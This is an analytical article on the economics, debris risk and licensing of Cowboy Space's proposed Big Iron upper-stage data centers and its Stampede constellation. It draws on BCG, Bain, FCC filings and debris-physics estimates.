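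The BCG study *Space-Based Data Centers* (Elbert, Werlé and colleagues, 2026) puts the 20-year cost of a megawatt at $660 million to $750 million in orbit and $230 million to $300 million on the ground. The premium of 2.5 to 3 times comes from these estimates, which assume that engineers have already solved the technical problems. Launch makes up about a fifth of the orbital cost and GPUs about half. Half of $660 million is more than the entire cost on the ground, so the operator must be spending much more on GPUs in orbit, presumably because it has to replace so many. Even with free launches, a megawatt in orbit would cost 2 to 2.4 times as much as one on the ground.

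Big Iron would not change this result much. Elbert and colleagues estimate that launching a gigawatt would cost $30 billion at $1,500 per kilogram. That implies 20 tonnes per megawatt, the same as Cowboy Space's lower figure from May. If Big Iron cut the launch cost from $30 million to $15 million per megawatt, the premium would fall by a tenth, to between 2.25 and 2.7. Elbert and colleagues' realistic scenario for the next five to ten years assumes that launch costs per kilogram fall by 67 percent and satellites weigh half as much. Launching a megawatt would then cost about $5 million, a third of the lowest estimate for Big Iron.

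In that scenario the premium is 1.8 if 30 percent of satellites fail, 1.6 if 20 percent fail and 1.5 if 10 percent fail. Lowering the failure rate from 30 to 20 percent cuts the total cost by 11 percent, the most the integrated design could save. If sharing parts between the rocket and the data center made Big Iron even slightly less reliable, the company could easily lose those savings.

Bain's *Orbital data centers beyond the grid* is more optimistic. It estimates that launch costs per unit of computing could fall by as much as 80 percent by 2035, and that orbital computing could approach cost parity with computing on the ground if satellite equipment also becomes cheaper and each rack uses more power. Cowboy Space would benefit from cheaper solar wings and denser racks, but so would its rivals. An 80 percent fall in launch costs probably depends on large reusable rockets, and Big Iron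 is not one of them.

Orbital data centers could make money without matching the cost of those on the ground. Elbert and colleagues think they could win 10 to 15 percent of the AI data center market by 2040 while remaining more expensive. Likely customers include governments that want to keep data off foreign networks and companies that process images from other satellites. Cowboy Space's work for NOAA on Reason-2 is of this kind. Such a market could support a smaller fleet than Stampede, but building fewer vehicles would make it harder to lower the cost of each.

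### Idle time and aging chips

Customers pay for computing, so what matters in the end is how much work a satellite does in its lifetime. The cost of each kilowatt-hour of computing is

(F + U + S + K) / (P · T · u · a)

where T is the satellite's life in hours, u is the share of that time when it has work to do and a is the average share of its processors that still run. On the low estimate, five years of perfect operation would cost $1.16 per kilowatt-hour. If a fifth of the computing were lost to dead chips, the cost would rise to $1.44, and if the rest were busy only 60 percent of the time, it would reach $2.41.

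Data centers on the ground also sit idle at times, but a satellite has more reasons to. Turyshev measures one of them as the amount of data a job exchanges with the ground per unit of energy. If this is too high for the laser links, the processors have to wait. Answering text questions needs little data, but generating video needs far more. He concludes that general computing for customers on the ground could pay off only if data traffic is low and the satellites are heavily used, last a long time and are very cheap.

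The Earth's shadow is a smaller problem. If the satellite almost stopped computing during each pass through the shadow, instead of carrying heavy batteries, it would lose only about 2 percent of its computing over a year.

Chip failures add more to the cost. Forethought assumes that 9 percent of chips stop working each year, based on Meta's experience with its training cluster. At that rate, about 225 of Big Iron's 360 GPUs would still work after five years. Averaged over its life, the satellite would deliver about 80 percent of its original computing power. An allowance of 25 percent would make up for that average loss, so the 38 percent allowance may be somewhat too high.

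Even chips that still work become outdated. On the ground, an owner can put new racks in the same building, which might serve four generations of chips in 20 years. In orbit, the wings, radiators and engine stay with the old chips. If customers lost interest in the processors after three years, the $25 million vehicle would cost $8.3 million a year instead of $5 million. Replacement matters enough that Turyshev has written a separate paper on its cost, according to Tomaswick (2026), in *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?*

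Old chips could earn money for longer in orbit than on the ground. A megawatt of computing on the ground uses about $700,000 of electricity a year, so an owner eventually shuts down old processors to free power for better ones. A satellite's electricity is free once its wings are open, so Cowboy Space could keep selling time on old chips at almost any price.

A separate satellite would have the same problem unless its owner could replace the computers without replacing the rest. Starcloud's proposed station would allow that, with computing modules that dock to a shared solar array. Each Big Iron upper stage would have its own built-in computers, so the simplest way to upgrade would be to launch another stage.

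### Losing five racks in a failed launch

A failed Big Iron launch would destroy $25.6 million of computers along with the stage and wings. If a share q of launches fails, each working satellite has to cover the losses, and its cost rises to

C / (1 − q)

At 2025's worldwide failure rate of 2.4 percent, launch failures add $1.2 million to $2.3 million per satellite. At 10 percent, which would be a respectable record for a new rocket's early years, they add $5.6 million to $10.4 million. The failure rate could be much higher for the first flights. Rocket Lab, Firefly and Relativity Space all failed to reach orbit on their first attempts.

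A failed launch would also destroy a separate satellite, but its owner can choose a proven rocket such as Falcon 9, which has failed on fewer than 1 percent of its launches. If Big Iron failed on 10 percent of launches instead of 1 percent, each working satellite would cost Cowboy Space an extra $5 million to $9 million. The shared hardware saves $2.1 million to $6.5 million, so in its early years Big Iron could lose more through failed launches than it gains from the integrated design. The company could limit its losses by flying the first vehicles with one rack or with old processors, but each flight would still use up an upper stage and a full set of wings.

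## Disposal, collision risk and licences

If Big Iron's upper stage failed after reaching its operating altitude, it would leave 15 tonnes or more of steel, wings and pressurized tanks in a crowded part of low Earth orbit, possibly for centuries. A rocket that fails during ascent leaves nothing in orbit.

If everything works, Big Iron needs one disposal, whereas an ordinary launch needs two, one for the upper stage and one for the satellite. But Big Iron would have to make its final burn after five years of radiation and wear, while an ordinary stage usually does so within hours of launch, when its engine and batteries are fresh.

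### How long a dead stage stays up

Even at these heights, a trace of air slows a satellite down. In a circular orbit, its height changes at a rate of

dh/dt = −ρ · (C · A / m) · √(μ · r)

where ρ is the air's density, C is a drag coefficient of about 2.2, A is the area facing the airflow, m is the mass, μ is the Earth's gravitational parameter and r is the distance from the Earth's center.

If a 20-tonne stage measuring 4.7 by 30 meters never opened its wings, it would present an average of about 120 square meters to the air as it tumbled. At 850 kilometers, it would lose about 175 meters of height a year. If it failed after opening 7,560 square meters of wings (the earlier estimate for silicon cells), it would present about 3,800 square meters and lose 5.5 kilometers a year.

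| Starting height | Time to fall, wings shut | Time to fall, wings open and tumbling |
|---|---|---|
| 700 km | 90 years | 3 years |
| 850 km | 550 years | 18 years |
| 1,000 km | 2,000 years | 65 years |

These are rough figures for average solar activity. The air at those altitudes can be ten times as dense when the Sun is active as when it is quiet.

The wings might not keep tumbling, because they are flexible and flexing would slowly damp the motion, as it did on Explorer 1. The Earth's gravity also pulls slightly harder on the lower parts of a large object, which tends to align a flat one with the plane of its orbit. The wings would then move through the air edge-on, and the satellite could stay up for centuries.

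Open wings bring a dead stage down sooner but make it a bigger target for debris, and the two effects cancel. Whether or not the wings are open, a stage falling from 850 kilometers has a total exposure (area multiplied by time in orbit) of about 66,000 square-meter-years. If one object larger than 10 centimeters crosses each 100,000 square meters per year, a plausible rate in these orbits, the stage has about an even chance of a serious collision before it comes down. A hit on a thin wing would make less debris than a hit on the tank.

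Cowboy Space could reduce the danger by opening and testing each satellite at about 400 kilometers first. A stage that failed there with its wings shut would fall within about eight months. But climbing to 850 kilometers on ammonia thrusters would use about 1.6 tonnes of propellant.

### What US rules require

NASA's (2018) standard for its own missions, *Process for Limiting Orbital Debris*, covers both satellites and the orbital stages of rockets. The FCC sets the rules for commercial satellites. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2024), a satellite that ends its mission below 2,000 kilometers and will fall without control must come down as soon as practicable, and within five years. A dead Big Iron at 850 kilometers would take longer than that to fall, whether its wings were open or shut.

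The FCC's *Mitigation of Orbital Debris in the New Space Age* (2020) also deals with people on the ground. The risk that a re-entering satellite causes a casualty must be below 1 in 10,000. The usual estimate is

E = n · Σ(0.6 + √Aᵢ)²

where n is the number of people per square meter under the orbit, Aᵢ is the area of each piece that reaches the ground and 0.6 meters allows for the size of a person. The Earth has about 16 people per square kilometer, counting the oceans. Three surviving pieces of one square meter each would give a risk of about 1 in 8,100, which is over the limit. Stainless steel melts at around 1,400 °C, and engines and steel tanks often survive re-entry. In May 2020 a Chinese rocket stage of about 20 tonnes came down without control, and long metal pipes landed in villages in Côte d'Ivoire. Big Iron will almost certainly need a controlled re-entry over empty ocean.

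The rules also require passivation, which means emptying tanks and batteries so they cannot explode. Big Iron has to keep pressurized ammonia and charged batteries for years, and if it lost contact with the ground, operators could not command it to empty them. In 2015, an American military weather satellite, DMSP-F13, broke up at about 840 kilometers, probably because a battery burst. In August 2024, a Chinese Long March 6A upper stage broke into hundreds of trackable pieces at about 800 kilometers.

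In its FCC application, Cowboy Space promises to put fail-safe mechanisms on all batteries and propellant tanks and to remove stored energy at the end of each satellite's life, according to New Space Economy. It also promises to carry no liquids that would persist as droplets. Droplets of liquid-metal coolant that leaked from Soviet radar satellites still orbit at about 900 kilometers, but ammonia would evaporate.

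### The disposal burn

To bring the stage down, its thrusters have to slow it until the low point of its orbit is deep in the atmosphere. The change in speed is

Δv = √(μ/r) · (1 − √(2rₚ / (r + rₚ)))

where r is the radius of the starting orbit and rₚ is the distance of the new low point from the Earth's center. Going from 800 kilometers to a low point of 50 takes about 210 meters per second. With a specific impulse of 300 seconds, which means an exhaust speed of about 2,940 meters per second, a 20-tonne vehicle would use about 1.4 tonnes of propellant. The amount ranges from 1.2 tonnes at 700 kilometers to 1.7 tonnes at 1,000. In the most optimistic mass budget for a 15-tonne satellite, only one tonne was left for batteries, pumps, gyroscopes, lasers and propellant together.

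Electrically heated ammonia could reach that exhaust speed, but its thrust may be too low. A 100-kilowatt thruster would have to fire for about 22 hours. It could lower the orbit a little on each pass, but the final push has to be quick so that the stage falls in the right place. That push, which lowers the orbit's low point from 250 to 50 kilometers, requires a speed change of about 58 meters per second. Even with the full megawatt going into thrusters, it would take 36 minutes, more than a third of an orbit. The Clydesdale is far too powerful to fire gently with the wings open, and its liquid oxygen would be gone long before then. Small chemical thrusters would solve this, but the stage would have to carry another system.

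If ammonia is both coolant and disposal propellant, one bad leak could stop the computers and strand the satellite. Losing electrical power would also be serious. Unheated ammonia leaves the thruster much more slowly, so the same maneuver would take about 3.8 tonnes of it.

One item on an FCC checklist (2024) is whether each satellite has at most a 1 in 100 chance of small debris or a meteoroid preventing its disposal. At the illustrative puncture rate from the cooling estimates, the pipes in Big Iron's skin and in 1,000 square meters of extra radiator would have about a 7 percent chance of a leak in five years. Big Iron would therefore fail the test if its coolant and disposal propellant shared one undivided ammonia supply. A simple remedy would be to store the 1.4 tonnes of disposal propellant in its own tank of about 2.3 cubic meters, behind a valve that no coolant leak can affect. Cowboy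 Space has not said publicly whether it will do this.

### Twenty thousand stages in traffic

Twenty thousand satellites of 15 tonnes each would have a total mass of 300,000 tonnes. In 2025 the European Space Agency estimated the mass of all human-made objects in Earth orbit at roughly 15,000 tonnes, so Stampede would add about 20 times that much. At May's figure of 20 to 25 tonnes per satellite, the total would be 400,000 to 500,000 tonnes.

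The Secure World Foundation argued in its comments to the FCC that limits that look strict for one satellite become loose at this scale. Its example was a 99 percent success rate for disposal. For Stampede, that would leave 200 dead satellites from every 20,000, or 40 a year with five-year lifetimes. If each took 18 years to fall, about 700 would be in orbit at any time. If they all settled edge-on and stayed up for 550 years, dead satellites would eventually outnumber working ones. A casualty risk of 1 in 10,000 per re-entry adds up to two expected casualties for every 20,000 satellites. MIT ARCLab's *ARCLab Statement on Orbital Carrying Capacity for Policymakers* similarly calls fixed rules for each spacecraft insufficient and proposes that regulators adjust limits as conditions in orbit change.

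In the application, Cowboy Space promises to maneuver each satellite to avoid collisions throughout its life and to keep the chance of hitting a large object below 1 in 1,000, New Space Economy reports. The FCC lets an operator count that risk as zero while a satellite can maneuver effectively.

Larger satellites have to maneuver more often to avoid collisions. When two objects pass close together and their positions are uncertain, the chance of a collision is roughly proportional to the area they present. A close pass with a one-in-a-million risk for a satellite 10 meters across would have a risk of about 1 in 8,000 for Big Iron's 132-by-73-meter rectangle seen face-on, which is above the 1-in-10,000 threshold at which many operators maneuver.

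Collision-avoidance maneuvers use little propellant. With half a day's warning, the satellite can move a kilometer along its orbit by changing its speed by less than a centimeter per second, which takes about 50 grams of heated ammonia. Coordinating thousands of satellites run by different operators is harder, especially in dawn-dusk orbits. Some satellites there fly north on the dawn side of the Earth and others on the dusk side, so the two groups circle in opposite directions. At the same altitude, they would meet twice per orbit at nearly 15 kilometers per second. Cowboy Space chose its altitudes partly to reduce overlap with other proposed constellations, but Starmind's six permitted shells now span 500 to 1,002 kilometers.

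Satellites cannot dodge debris too small to track. Pieces larger than 1 centimeter are about 24 times as common as those larger than 10 centimeters, so at the rate assumed earlier, pieces larger than 1 centimeter would hit each satellite's wings about once a year. Most hits would punch a hole and disable a few solar cells. The full fleet would take nearly 20,000 hits a year, and each would create some new fragments.

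### Metal in the air, light in the sky

With the constellation at full size, about 4,000 satellites would re-enter each year. Together they would weigh 60,000 tonnes, roughly four times the mass of meteoroids that reaches the Earth annually. Steering them toward an ocean would protect people but would not keep the vaporized metal out of the upper atmosphere.

Atmospheric scientists worry mainly about aluminum, because aluminum oxide can help destroy ozone. If a tenth of each satellite were aluminum, the fleet would bring down about 6,000 tonnes of it a year, compared with perhaps 150 tonnes from meteoroids. In 2023 scientists reported finding metals from burned-up spacecraft in about a tenth of the larger sulfuric-acid particles they sampled in the stratosphere. Big Iron's steel hull would add chromium and nickel, but mostly iron, which meteoroids already supply. The Secure World Foundation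 told the FCC that the combined effects of re-entry on this scale are "not yet fully understood."

Astronomers object to the sunlight the satellites would reflect. A satellite 132 meters long and 850 kilometers overhead would look about as wide as Jupiter, so a small telescope could show its shape. Its dawn-dusk orbit would keep it sunlit and place it high in the sky at twilight, when some surveys search for asteroids close to the Sun. Its wings would face the Sun and so appear nearly edge-on from directly below, which would reduce the problem slightly. According to New Space Economy, Cowboy Space has promised to reduce reflections and work with astronomers but has given no brightness figures.

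### The Stampede application

Cowboy Space needs an FCC license because it will send commands to its satellites by radio. The FCC's *Applications Accepted for Filing* (2026) dates the application to 11 May 2026 and records its acceptance on 12 June. Acceptance meant only that the application had passed an initial review, and the commission reserved the right to return it. On 18 June, Yaffe met Commissioner Olivia Trusty and staff from another commissioner's office. The only line on space safety in Yaffe's slides is a promise to follow FCC rules and best practices.

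Cowboy Space applied before finishing the design and would need a license modification before starting service, isstracker.pl reports. So even a quick approval would not settle the details of disposal. The Secure World Foundation objected on 10 July that a promise to comply cannot replace the numerical risk assessment the rules call for. It noted that on disposal, the application offered only a general statement that the satellites would meet the rules. The *Orbital Debris Assessment Report (ODAR)* in Starcloud's own application goes further, answering the FCC's debris questions item by item.

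Cowboy Space also asked the FCC to waive seven rules. The most important requires an operator to launch half its constellation within six years of getting a license and the rest within nine. If the FCC granted a license in early 2027 and Big Iron first flew in late 2028, the company would have a little over four years to launch the first half, 10,000 satellites, or about 2,400 a year. Cowboy Space argues that the deadlines exist to stop companies hoarding radio frequencies, and that Stampede would use very little radio because lasers would carry its data. That is a good argument about spectrum, but it doesn't address the physical space the satellites would occupy.

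The foundation wants the FCC to deny or postpone all the waivers until the agency has enough detail to judge the full constellation. The foundation also suggests approving a demonstration first and expanding the license only if that goes well. This approach would suit Big Iron, since nobody yet knows whether the stage can convert itself into a satellite.

Nexithon Technologies describes the Space Bureau's letter of 28 August as a deficiency letter. SatNews took the headline of *The FCC Asked Cowboy Space How Big Its Satellites Are* (2026) from the letter's basic question about dimensions. The company announced the size in October but has apparently not published a reply to the letter. It has answered at least some outside critics. The environmental group CSE lists a comment on Stampede and a reply to the company's "consolidated opposition" on its website, alongside its *FAA NPRM Waiver of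 Environmental Rules at Launch Sites* (2026).

During the review, the FCC updated its space licensing rules at its July and August meetings, as Heitmann, Mercer and Brown (2026) report in *FCC Download*. In a letter to a member of Congress, the FCC explained that it had revised the order to spell out the legal limits of its public-interest review. Environmental and scientific groups wanted a broader review and petitioned the commission to stop licensing orbital data centers until it had studied their combined environmental effects, according to Earthjustice's *Coalition Calls for Rigorous Federal Review of Space-Based Data Center Proposals*.

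The commission did not wait and approved Starmind, with up to a million satellites, on 25 November. It ruled that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, reports that this was the only such application the commission had approved. Stampede was still pending at the end of November.

The Starmind license is somewhat encouraging for Cowboy Space. It requires SpaceX to launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040, and does not require a bond. On the same schedule, Cowboy Space would have to launch one Stampede satellite within seven years and 2,000 within nine. The first deadline looks achievable even if Big Iron is several years late.

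Altitude could be an obstacle for Stampede, whose satellites would all fly at 700 kilometers or more. The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only below 600 kilometers, although SpaceX's layout puts nearly all the satellites higher, according to Canales (2026) in *Starmind*. Canales used to work at Viasat, which opposed the application. In January, the commission had also postponed a decision on 14,988 Starlink satellites intended for orbits above 600 kilometers, SatNews reports.

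If the fleet orbited below 600 kilometers, failed satellites would stay in orbit for much less time. From that height, the stage in the earlier example would fall in about 20 years with its wings shut, or within a year if its wings were open and it was tumbling. But a lower fleet would spend more time in the Earth's shadow and need more propellant to counter drag, and Cowboy Space would have to change its application.

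### Licenses to launch

The Stampede application does not cover the rocket, so Cowboy Space will need a separate license from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which reviews the danger to people on the ground, the company's insurance and the environmental effects of the launches. The expected number of casualties among the public may not exceed 1 in 10,000 for each launch. The same license can cover the first stage's landing, but a company that runs its own launch site may also need a site license.

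Big Iron fits awkwardly into these rules because they treat the upper stage as part of the rocket. Under them, an orbital launch without a returning stage lasts at least until the operator last exercises control over the vehicle in orbit, which, read literally, means a Big Iron launch would last five years. The usual requirement to vent pressurized tanks and discharge batteries when the launch is over would also disable the data center. The FAA will presumably agree with Cowboy Space on a moment when the upper stage legally becomes a satellite and the FCC takes over. Which agency's rule applies matters because in 2023 the FAA proposed giving companies 25 years to remove spent upper stages, compared with the five years the FCC allows for satellites.

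The number of launches may be harder to settle. Canales counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared across three sites, and Stampede at full size would need about 28 times as many.

The federal government is trying to allow more launches. In a memorandum of 20 August, the president told agencies to look for ways to expand launch and re-entry infrastructure, ExecutiveGov reports. The FAA has proposed waiving some legal requirements for commercial launches, including environmental ones. Earthjustice (2026) replied that Congress wrote the 1984 launch law to combine the approvals into one permit, not to exempt rockets from other laws. The outcome matters more to Cowboy Space than to companies that already have working launch sites.
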